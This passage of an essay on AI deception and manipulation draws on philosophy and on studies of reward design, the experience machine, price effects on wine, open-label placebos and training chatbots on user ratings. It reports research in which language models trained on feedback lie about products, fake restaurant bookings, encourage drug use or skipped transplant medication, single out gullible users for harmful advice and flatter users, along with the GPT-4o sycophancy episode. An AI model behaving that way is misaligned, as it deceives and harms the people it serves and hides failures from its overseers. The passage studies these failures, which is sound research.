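Requiring intent causes the same problem here as with the flattering editor. *AI Deception* (2025) avoids it by counting a system as deceptive if its signals systematically cause false beliefs that change people's actions in the system's favour. Researchers can test for that without deciding whether a model has intentions. But a magician whose tricks earn applause also seems to meet this definition, so it too needs an exception for consent.

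The philosopher Michael Klenk takes a middle position. He argues that manipulators are negligent because they don't care whether their method shows people a good reason to think, feel or act as the manipulator wants. On this account, a developer who trained an editor on novelists' ratings without checking whether it was flattering them would bear some blame, even if nobody planned the flattery.

### Removing the incentive to influence people

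A more cautious approach is to stop an agent from gaining anything by influencing people's minds. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage by deliberate action.

They list several reasons why a reward might be hard to specify. The most troublesome here is that the possible states may have no ethical ranking, or that it may be wrong to write one down. With a user's political beliefs, for example, a more careful reward function wouldn't help, because any reward for having certain beliefs ranks them.

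Their method rewards the agent only for effects that don't pass through the delicate state. The developer estimates what that state would have been if the agent had taken some default action, and calculates the reward using that estimate. In their simplest example, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. If the reward is calculated as though the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route.

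This would fail badly for a comedian. Suppose, in an application that isn't in the paper, that a developer treats the audience's amusement as delicate and makes silence the default action. The reward is then calculated as though the audience had sat through silence, so the best joke gets no more reward than the worst, and the comedian has no incentive to be funny. Playing recorded laughter into the microphone, a form of what Everitt and colleagues call reward-input tampering, still raises the reward because its effect doesn't pass through anyone's amusement.

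The developer can do better by choosing the delicate state more narrowly. In a simulated recommender system, Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since a system may fairly earn loyalty through good service. For a political satirist, the audience's amusement could be a legitimate target while their voting intentions are delicate. The developer can't treat every belief as delicate, because a joke often has to make people expect one thing and then give them another.

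Even then, the satirist might change people's votes by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call a state *stable* if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to harm it, and compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure but would survive being used as a mallet. Their simulated users' preferences weren't stable. The users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat, and removing the incentive slowed the drift without stopping it. Similarly, if a satirist's funniest material is also the most contemptuous, the audience may leave with more contempt even though the satirist gained nothing from that.

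### When the influence changes the standard

Consent is harder to interpret when the influence changes the person who gives it. Readers who once found difficult novels dull may be grateful to a writer who taught them to love such books, but someone whom a recommender system has drawn into conspiracy theories may be grateful too.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a person whose way of evaluating things can change, partly because of what an AI does. They compare eight objectives a designer might give the AI.

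An example, which isn't theirs, shows how the objectives differ. An AI chooses four books for a reader, each either a familiar thriller or a demanding novel. Under the reader's original taste, a thriller scores 6 and a demanding novel 3. Reading one demanding novel permanently changes this taste, and under the educated taste a thriller scores 4 and a demanding novel 9. Without the AI, the reader would have read four thrillers.

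| Objective | How it judges the books | What the AI chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the reader's taste at the time | Demanding novels (30 against 24) |
| Final reward | By the taste the reader ends up with | Demanding novels (36 against 24) |
| Initial reward | By the original taste | Thrillers |
| Natural shifts reward | By the taste the reader would have had without the AI | Thrillers |
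| Constrained real-time reward | By the taste at the time, but the AI may not alter how taste develops | Thrillers |
| Myopic reward | By the taste at the time, ignoring all later books | Thrillers |
| Privileged reward | By whichever taste the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | By every taste the reader could have, each of which must find the result at least as good as having no AI | Thrillers |

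Every number in the table could stay the same if the demanding novels were replaced with conspiracy videos. Most people would then want the AI to choose the thrillers, though many would want it to broaden the reader's taste when the alternative is demanding novels. Carroll and colleagues make this point with a user called Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. The same mathematics can also describe influence that seems desirable, so we may not be able to tell from the mathematics alone which objective is right.

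ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, does allow some influence. If demanding novels also scored 6 by the original taste, the AI would choose them, because they would be no worse by that taste and better by the educated one. When the two tastes conflict, as in the table, the AI often has to leave things as they are.

Serving a person's original preferences isn't always safe either. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition motivates him to become a poet, and he then dislikes the life. The AI would keep encouraging him, because it still judges by the ambition he started with.

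Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. A designer can accept only improvements that are good by every standard, which may produce an AI that does nothing, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting this wrong. The designer would face this choice even with perfect knowledge of people's preferences. They add that standard RLHF resembles the final-reward objective, because people compare answers after reading them, when the answers may already have flattered or misled them. They remain cautiously optimistic, since people often manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

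Looking at the means shows how the reader's taste came to change, which the table leaves out. A reader who signed up for a course on difficult novels asked for the change. The 2024 model can express such a wish only indirectly, because each taste in it is used to score the AI's actions and not the move from one taste to another. The 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues suggests asking people directly. A platform could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and ask after a change whether they approve of the change.

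Neither answer is fully reliable. Bob's later answer reflects the taste that the influence produced, so he would approve, and his earlier answer comes before he knows what it is like to enjoy the novels. When the two answers agree, as they would for most students who chose a course and were glad they took it, there is little to object to.

### Whether "fair" hides a value judgement

A critic can say that "fair" is just a word for influence the speaker approves of. Someone who shares a satirist's politics may call the jokes fair comment, while an opponent calls them manipulation.

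If manipulation means wrongful influence, nobody can find out whether an act was wrong by first establishing that it was manipulative. The philosopher Allen Wood therefore prefers definitions that refer to objective facts, which can then serve as reasons for approving or condemning an act. Anne Barnhill suggests that people working on practical questions should identify the particular feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that sort of influence is a problem. This can work well because anybody can check whether the shop's offer really ends when the timer reaches zero, whether the editor gives bad drafts the same praise as good ones, and whether the customer-service agent kept asking after the caller had said no.

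Somebody still has to decide which facts count, and Carroll and colleagues found such decisions hidden in technical choices. Measuring a system's influence against how users' preferences would have changed without it treats that change as an acceptable baseline, even though users might have become more polarized. Deciding which parts of a person's mind are delicate also means judging which parts an AI may try to change.

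The critic is right that the line between fair and unfair means isn't neutral. But the other views that allow for faking also require judgements, such as how much an informed evaluator should know or how much weight to give the experience part of a goal. Where the line is drawn hardly matters for the fake timer, because almost any list of unfair means would include it. It matters much more for Kőszegi's doctor, who hides a poor prognosis out of kindness. Judged by its means, the false reassurance is unfair to most patients, because they came for medical advice and have no reason to suspect another aim. The same words may not be unfair to a patient who has asked not to hear bad news.

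## Does a good experience lose value when it rests on a false belief?

Suppose a doctor falsely reassures a patient, who has some months of real hope and dies without learning the truth. The views differ first on how much those months were worth. If the hope was as good for the patient as it felt, that supports the view that success is simply a good impression. If the false belief made the hope worth less, then even a task that is only about experience has a factual part, because the beliefs behind the enjoyment can be true or false.

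### Nozick's experience machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a person's brain so that the person thinks they are writing a great novel or making a friend while they float in a tank. Customers choose their experiences from a large library, two years at a time, and don't know they are in the tank while they are there.

Nozick expects us to refuse, and gives three reasons. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years isn't brave or kind or witty. We may also want contact with something deeper than a world people made up. Nozick concludes that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

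The experience machine argument is aimed at any theory on which a person's wellbeing depends only on their mental states, the best known being hedonism, which counts only pleasure and pain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that the argument can't be a strict proof, because most people might care about reality and be wrong to. It works better as an inference to the best explanation: if nearly everybody cares about reality for its own sake, a likely explanation is that it is valuable.

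Living a whole life in a tank is very different from hearing a joke or using a web page, and Nozick accepts that the machine's pleasures might be fine in limited doses. A passage added in 1989 is closer to ordinary work. It describes a man whose life few people would want for their own children. He is proud of his art, but the critics and his friends only pretend to admire it and snicker behind his back. His partner is unfaithful, his children detest him, and he never finds out.

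According to Nozick, the man takes pleasure in people admiring his work, not merely in thinking that they do. He believes they admire it and wants that to be true. The novelist whose AI editor praises a weak draft is in the same position on a smaller scale. The praise is pleasant because it seems to be information about the draft's quality. Enjoying a hot bath, by contrast, doesn't depend on believing much about it.

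### Whether people would unplug

For decades, philosophers mostly assumed that people would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, presented the scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused had an irrelevant reason, because they rejected some condition of the scenario. Some worried, for instance, that the machine might break down.

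A more general problem is *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes experiments in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and then let them swap. Only about 10% did, though random assignment should have given about half of them the item they liked less. Plugging into Nozick's machine means giving up a familiar life, so people might refuse even if they didn't care about reality.

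De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested for this bias by reversing the choice. He told students that their lives so far had been a simulation and asked whether they wanted to unplug. Some heard nothing about their real lives, while others heard that they were really in a maximum security prison, or were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that only half of the Monaco group would unplug. De Brigard concludes that refusing Nozick's machine is not evidence that people value being in touch with reality.

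Each group had only 24 students, so the split over Monaco was twelve against twelve. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the reversed story also has its own bias, because the machine is now the status quo.

Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without knowing it. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one of them permanently, and a small majority of students thought he should choose the machine.

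Rowland noticed that this version still offers Boris far more pleasure in the machine, so someone could value reality and still choose the machine because the extra pleasure matters more to them. Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy, and almost no one chose the machine. Seven of the eight people who did had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

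*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports two later surveys that offered people a machine for themselves. In one version, all their family and friends had already moved into their own machines.

| Survey | Choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Plug into Nozick's machine | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay plugged in, real life not described | 24 | 46% |
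| De Brigard | Stay plugged in, or go to prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay plugged in, or be rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | For Boris, with more pleasure in the machine | 77 | 55% |
| Rowland | For Boris, with equal pleasure | 81 | 10% |
| Weijers | Plug in, leaving family and friends behind | 140 | 42% |
| Weijers | Plug in after family and friends have done so | 101 | 68% |

Status quo bias explains part of the resistance to the machine, but probably not most of it. Support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in the Boris scenario than in Nozick's. Weijers attributes 12 of those points to neutralising the status quo, 12 to having people choose for a stranger, and 16 to removing other distractions from the story.

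Rowland's result shows that most people give reality some weight, though not how much. When both lives are equally happy, people give up no happiness by choosing reality, so even a faint preference for it or a lingering doubt about the machine is enough to decide their choice. Weijers calls this the freebie problem. Most of De Brigard's students would not accept prison for the sake of reality, which gives some idea of how much happiness people would give up for it.

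The last two rows suggest that people value reality largely for the other people in it. Weijers takes them to show that reality isn't all that good without one's family. But the machine would have supplied improved copies of the same relatives, and nobody inside could have told the difference. So people who stayed out for their actual relatives cared about something beyond their own experience.

People's willingness to accept an artificial experience also depends on how it is delivered. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of people would plug into an experience machine but 53% would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who takes the pill goes on living among real people and things. The same is true of most work people ask of an AI, so their aversion to the machine is a poor guide to how much a false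 belief spoils an evening's entertainment.

The surveys count against strict hedonism, because hardly anyone is indifferent to whether a pleasure rests on a false belief when the amount of pleasure is equal. They also don't support the opposite extreme, that a pleasure based on a mistake is worthless. For an agent with an experiential task, a false belief seems to be a drawback that enough pleasure can outweigh, and a bigger drawback when the belief is about whether other people love or admire us.

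### The price of wine

In Nozick's example, the man's mistake is about what he is enjoying. A false belief can also change how the thing itself feels.

*Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness* (Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which 20 volunteers sipped wine in a brain scanner. They thought they were tasting five wines priced from $5 to $90 a bottle, but there were only three, and two appeared twice at different prices. One $90 wine was presented once at its true price and once as a $10 wine. People liked it more at $90, and a brain region associated with pleasantness was more active. Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception* reports that when they later tasted the samples without prices, they preferred the cheapest wine.

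Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, cautioned that the scans showed only that the region was more active, though he found it hard to believe that the experience itself was unaffected. In *How context alters value* (2017), Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues found a similar effect with identical wines and traced it to the brain's valuation system working with part of the prefrontal cortex.

The effect is less consistent outside a scanner. *Price information influences the subjective experience of wine* (Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues, 2021) reports a tasting for 140 visitors to a public event at the University of Basel. On a scale from 1 to 6, a 10-franc wine scored 2.53 for pleasantness with its true price and 3.04 when labelled as 40 francs. Labelling a 65-franc wine as 16 francs made no significant difference. Neither false price changed how intense people found the taste. The researchers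 made several comparisons without correcting for the number of tests, so the half-point gain needs replication.

People who tasted the cheap wine without being told a price also rated it 2.53, so the true price did not lower its rating. If success requires an informed impression, the false label inflated the rating by about half a point, but if a good impression is enough, the label gave the drinkers a nicer glass of wine.

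Rangel's explanation of the effect gives some support to the first of these readings. The brain registers pleasure partly to learn what is worth repeating, and since price usually goes with quality, it makes sense to take price into account. A false price therefore makes the wine more enjoyable but also misleads the drinker about what is worth repeating. Someone who enjoys a cheap wine under an expensive label may then buy the expensive one.

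This harm depends on what the person does because of the false belief. A guest who believes a host's inflated price loses very little if they never buy wine, but a restaurant customer who pays extra for the label loses money on every glass. Werner and colleagues told their visitors about the trick immediately afterwards, and all 140 agreed to let them use the data. The visitors had drunk the wine for free, so this is weak evidence about how paying customers would react.

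Hosts may not need to lie, because a true belief can also improve an experience. Almenberg and Dreber found that revealing a high price before a tasting raised women's ratings but not men's, and that revealing a low price didn't lower ratings.

### Placebos without deception

Medical researchers can directly test how much of a benefit depends on a false belief by removing the false belief and seeing how much of the benefit remains. In an *open-label placebo* trial, doctors give patients an inactive pill and tell them it is inactive.

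Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues (2010), in *Placebos without Deception*, tested openly labelled placebos with 80 people who had irritable bowel syndrome. They gave half of them pills, explaining that these were like sugar pills and that such pills had produced improvement in earlier studies through mind-body processes. The other half received no pills but had the same contact with staff. After three weeks, 59% of those taking the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the others.

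In a larger trial, *Open-label placebo vs double-blind placebo for irritable bowel syndrome*, Anthony Lembo and colleagues (2021) divided 262 patients into three main groups. One group knowingly took a placebo, another took a placebo knowing only that it might be either a placebo or peppermint oil, and the third took no pills. Their symptoms improved by an average of about 91, 100 and 52 points respectively on a 500-point scale. The open placebo therefore had roughly four fifths of the concealed placebo's advantage over no pills, and the difference between the two placebos could easily be chance.

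Patients scored their own symptoms in both trials, and those without pills knew they weren't getting them. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore reflect politeness from patients who got pills or disappointment from those who didn't. Even so, the results suggest that a doctor who wants to comfort a patient has more honest options than Kőszegi's doctor, who can only recommend one of two treatments.

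The open placebo still works partly through belief, because the patients hear an encouraging account of what placebos can do, but the belief no longer has to be false. A developer can run the same comparison on any agent that pleases people by misleading them. If most of the pleasure survives when users know the truth, there is little excuse for hiding it. If none survives, the pleasure depended on the false belief.

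### Kind deceptions in software

Interface designers have long deceived users for their own good. *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction* (Eytan Adar, Desney Tan and Jaime Teevan, 2013) uses the term "benevolent deception" for deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. One of its examples is a 1960s electronic telephone exchange that sometimes connected callers to a wrong number when it failed to place a call properly. Callers assumed they had misdialled, hung up and tried again, and still believed that the telephone system was reliable.

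Most callers probably wouldn't mind much on learning this. They lost a few seconds, and an error message would have wasted about as much time. The stranger who got out of the bath to answer the phone has more reason to complain. A business choosing between telephone companies might also object, because it needed to know how reliable the exchange was.

In *The Labor Illusion* (2011), Ryan Buell and Michael Norton had people use a simulated travel website that either returned flights at once or made them wait. Some of those who waited saw a running display of the airlines that the site was searching. Seeing the work made people value the service more, and they could even prefer a site that made them wait to one that gave identical results instantly. Buell and Norton argue that people thought the site was making an effort for them and felt inclined to return the favour. But a display of effort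 could backfire when the results were poor.

A flight-search site that really takes ten seconds to search, and shows which airlines it is checking, tells its users the truth, so they would have nothing to object to if they learned how it works. If the site already has the flights, it makes users wait while it pretends to search. Some might still not mind, just as few people resent a restaurant for arranging the food nicely. But if they chose the site because it seemed to search more thoroughly than its rivals, the display misled them about the flights, and they may have missed a cheaper one elsewhere.

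Asking whether users would object is therefore a useful test, but the answer depends on what they relied on and varies between users. Designers are poor judges of it because they benefit from assuming that users wouldn't object. Asking a few users to rate the site again after learning the truth would be more reliable.

### Who wrote it

A text's origin can also change how readers experience it, even when the words stay the same. In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI* (2025), Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that tells one trivial story in 99 different styles. They showed 556 people passages by Queneau and versions written by the language model GPT-4. Some readers saw no authorship labels, some saw correct ones and some saw swapped ones.

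The labels moved readers' preferences by 13.7 percentage points towards whatever they thought a human had written, a fairly small effect by the usual standards (Cohen's *h*, which measures the difference between two proportions, was 0.28). Thirteen AI models given the same task showed a 34.3-point bias in the same direction, so replacing human evaluators with AI ones doesn't remove the problem.

Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans found that readers rated creative writing about 6% lower when they were told that an AI had produced it. Their paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, covers 16 experiments with more than 27,000 people. The drop persisted across many variations in the texts and the questions.

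An agent trained on readers' ratings could therefore get slightly higher ratings by passing its work off as a person's. One can describe the increase as inflation or as the removal of a prejudice against AI writing.

The argument that readers are prejudiced is that the words are the same whichever author is named. If a reader calls a sentence inventive under Queneau's name and mechanical under GPT-4's, at least one of those judgements is not about the sentence. When the labels were swapped, readers judged Queneau's own prose less favourably because they thought a machine had written it. Hume wanted critics to set aside friendship or enmity with the author, and hiding the author's name is the simplest way to do that.

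The case for inflation is that many readers want more than the words. Someone who reads a poem about a dead child may be moved because they think a parent wrote it. Like Nozick's artist, they take pleasure or comfort in something they believe is true. If they would rate the poem lower after learning that a parent didn't write it and thinking it over, then authorship was part of what they wanted, and hiding it made them overrate the poem. In the formal model, authorship then belongs in the factual part of the goal.

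Leaving a text unlabeled can mislead readers as effectively as putting a false name on it. Readers assume that somebody lived the events in a memoir, so a missing label has the same effect as one saying a human wrote it. On a weather report, a missing label conveys very little.

The published penalties can't settle the question, because a single rating combines how readers judge the writing with how they feel about its author. Researchers could separate the two by asking readers to rate clarity or rhythm, which depend only on the words, and then asking whether they mind who the author was. If readers rated clarity lower after learning who the author was, that would be prejudice. But a reader who finds the poem just as well made and no longer wants to keep it has made no mistake about the poem.

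Disclosing that a machine made something need not make the experience less valuable. The machine jokes told by Huang and colleagues' comedy agent even depend on the audience knowing that a machine is telling them. Hardly anyone has a reason to care who wrote a set of assembly instructions as long as the shelf stays up. But a publisher who invents an author and a childhood for a machine-written memoir can't use that excuse, because readers paid to read about a real childhood.

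## Do ratings in the moment match what people judge later?

A reader may give a memoir five stars on finishing it, then one star after learning that the childhood it describes was invented. Developers mostly collect the early rating because it is easy to collect and available immediately. That rating is enough if success only means making a good impression. But if the impression must also be informed, the later rating is the better measure, and it matters whether training makes the two ratings diverge.

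### Chatbots that know more than the customer

*RLHS*, by Kaiqu Liang and colleagues, compares early and late ratings of chatbots that help people choose products in an online shop, restaurants or online courses. In each conversation, the user can pick one of three options or none. Each option has a price and eight features, such as a television's resolution or a course's feedback policy. Only the chatbot sees the whole list, so the user has to ask about the options. Sometimes the list doesn't specify a feature, and the honest answer is that the chatbot doesn't know.

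Each user has a requirement, for example that a television must have 8K resolution. The researchers compute the true utility of the user's choice as follows:

- Choosing nothing is worth 0.
- Choosing an option that fails the requirement is worth −1.
- Choosing an option that meets the requirement is worth the lowest price of any suitable option, divided by the price the user paid.

If two 8K televisions cost, say, $1,000 and $1,600, buying the cheaper one is worth 1 and buying the more expensive one is worth 0.625.

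A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the users during training, and smaller Llama models played the chatbot. In one version the simulated user rated the service as soon as the conversation ended. In the other, which the researchers call hindsight simulation, the user first learned how the choice had turned out. For the shop, with Llama-2-7B as the chatbot, the results were:

| When the user gave feedback | Training method | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
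|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of the conversation | PPO | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| At the end of the conversation | DPO | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| After a simulated outcome | PPO | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a simulated outcome | DPO | 0.35 | 0.18 |

PPO trains the chatbot by having a reward model score the new answers it keeps trying, while DPO trains it directly on a fixed set of comparisons. Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell, and the gap was wider with PPO. Customers of these chatbots reported satisfaction near the top of the scale, but on average they would have been better off buying nothing. The restaurant and course settings showed the same pattern.

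The chatbots earned high ratings in the moment by making false claims. One told a shopper who needed 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight feedback said that none of the televisions had it.

Training on immediate feedback also made a model slightly less honest outside the shop. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, a Llama-3-8B model's average score for avoiding made-up answers was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training with hindsight instead.

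### Foresight and hindsight

According to Liang and colleagues, the problem arises because an early rating includes a prediction. A shopper who rates a shopping chatbot before their television arrives is partly rating how good they expect the television to be, and the chatbot shaped that expectation.

Let k be the moment when the conversation ends. The person's utility is the sum of the rewards r that they receive from then on:

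U = the sum, from t = k to t = k + N, of γᵗ × rₜ.

N is how far ahead the sum looks, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. There are two ways to estimate this utility at time k:

- The *foresight value* is the average of U over the states of the world that the person considers possible after the conversation, weighted by how likely the person thinks they are.
- The *hindsight value* is the average of U over the states that a separate world model considers possible, where the world model hasn't read the conversation.

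The person's state of mind affects both values because it determines whether they buy the television. In the foresight value only, it also affects the forecast of how the purchase will turn out.

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells a shopper that a television has 8K resolution, and the shopper becomes 90% sure that it does. (This example isn't from the paper.) A television with 8K is worth 1 to the shopper and one without it is worth −1, so the foresight value of buying is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the chatbot is honest, the shopper buys nothing, which has a value of 0. Training on foresight therefore favours the lie. A world model with the correct facts gives the purchase a hindsight value of −1, so training on hindsight favours honesty.

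This still works if the world model is somewhat wrong. If it gives the television a 20% chance of having 8K resolution, the hindsight value of the purchase is −0.6, which is still worse than buying nothing. The lie would raise the chatbot's reward only if the world model put that chance above 50%, and nothing the chatbot says can change the estimate. When the researchers used the small chatbot's own model to simulate outcomes, utility after PPO training was 0.12, slightly below the 0.18 reached with the large model.

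Hindsight also has to look far enough ahead. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, comparing two policies over N steps gives a difference in utility within

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

of the true difference. With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total can reach 10. The possible error is then about 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. A rating from the day after delivery can miss most of what matters about a television that breaks in its second year.

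### Two hundred shoppers

The researchers then replaced the simulated users with 200 people, recruited online, across ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained on hindsight. Each person received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

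| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers gave the two chatbots similar first ratings. For the chatbot trained with hindsight, these ratings correlated with how well the purchases turned out, and the average rating barely changed after customers learned the outcome. For the other chatbot, first ratings did not correlate significantly with outcomes. So whether an early rating is informative depends partly on whether the chatbot was trained to raise it.

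The drop from 3.74 to 2.65 is a direct estimate of how far the first impression exceeded an informed one. This was an easy case to measure because the researchers chose the requirement, so there was a right answer, and buyers learned it within the same session. Nobody spent their own money or lived with the television. A person who asks a chatbot whether to leave a marriage will never learn the right answer so clearly.

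### What the hindsight formula leaves out

The sum in the formula starts at k, when the conversation is over, so it leaves out the pleasure of the conversation itself. For a joke, that pleasure is the whole value. Under this definition, a good joke and a bad one have the same utility if neither affects the rest of the listener's day. The same applies to a talk with a bereaved person who wants company for twenty minutes and has no decision to make.

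*RLHS* criticises ordinary RLHF for relying mostly on immediate ratings, which may miss what happens after the interaction. But its own utility counts only what happens afterwards, so in the mixed goal with a factual part and an experience part, it gives experience during the conversation zero weight.

One could fix the formula by starting the sum at the first message. Hindsight ratings may already reflect the conversation in part, because the evaluator remembers it as well as the outcome. But a shopper who has just discovered a lie may rate the conversation lower too, so it would be better to ask about the conversation when it ends and about its results later.

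### Training on the thumbs-up button

The simulated shoppers judged badly because they lacked a fact, but users may also reward a chatbot for encouraging something they half know is bad for them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained a safety-tuned Llama-3-8B model over several rounds of conversations with simulated users. Each round trained the model towards the conversations the users liked best and away from those they liked least.

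Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four kinds of conversation:

- *Therapy-like talks.* A chef who had given up heroin after an overdose was tempted to use it before a critic's visit. The model called a small hit a great idea.
- *Bookings.* The restaurant's reservation system was down, and the model told a couple that it had booked their anniversary table.
- *Advice on a decision.* An organ-transplant patient was unsure about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents rejection, and the model encouraged a break.
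- *Politics.* The model agreed with users' opinions however extreme they were.

Collecting the rating after the couple reached the restaurant would solve the problem in the booking example. The transplant example is harder. In that simulation, the user skipped the drug, reported feeling free, and kept chatting happily, so the harmful choice could raise the ratings that followed it. Even a rating collected the next day might well reward the bad advice, because the damage may take longer than a day to show.

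In a second experiment, only 2% of the users in the therapy-like conversations would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from notes about their past conversations and gave nearly everyone else sensible advice. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a restaurant owner named Mateo tells the model he has been shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes described Mateo as independent, the model praised his courage in admitting the problem and offered to explore its causes. When they described him as gullible, it answered the same message by blaming his staff for being weak and telling him that his wife should be more submissive.

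This can happen without a malicious designer, because the model gets the highest average rating by treating the two kinds of user differently, as useful personalisation also does. An average satisfaction score would not reveal the problem, because the few users who get terrible advice are pleased with it.

Standard tests didn't reveal much either. Scores on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language often barely changed, and in the 2% experiment they were no different from the original model's. Adding ordinary safety training data, even as three quarters of the total, improved the benchmark scores but did little to stop the behaviour in therapy-like conversations.

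The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model went from lying to subtly talking users out of booking. One user wanted a pass for a film festival and wondered whether subtitles would be tiring. When the booking tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. A user who takes that advice never finds out that the booking failed, so a developer who waits for the user's later rating wouldn't learn of the failure either.

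All of these users were simulated, and the researchers prompted some of them to reward harmful answers. The experiments show what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues think it plausible that a small minority of real people would give similar feedback in some settings. They add that paid labellers are less exposed to this targeting, because a model usually knows nothing about the particular labeller who will judge it.

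### The GPT-4o update

A milder version of the same problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

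According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's models learn from several reward signals at once, for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The clicks probably contributed, but the account doesn't isolate their effect.

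Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests that could have stopped the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the positive signals from users and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

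The experts noticed something that thousands of clicks had not revealed, which modestly supports relying on practised judges of the kind Hume wanted. Their complaint was vague, though, and OpenAI reports that several were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy itself.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials look good.

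The episode shows that a company with very large amounts of immediate feedback misjudged what it was releasing. Neither account reports how individual users' ratings changed over time, so we can't tell from them how many people who clicked thumbs-up would have wanted to take it back.

### Advice that takes the user's side

The most direct evidence on how flattering advice affects people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026). The researchers first measured how often 11 leading models approve of what a user has done. On general requests for advice, the models approved about 48% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that all of these posters had behaved badly,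 but the models sided with them 51% of the time on average.

The Decoder describes one such post, by someone who had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply was that visitors to such parks are meant to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a quarrel and read a reply that either backed them or told them they were at fault. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Compared with people who got the critical version, those who got the flattering one answered as follows:

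| | Imagined quarrels (two experiments) | Real quarrels |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |

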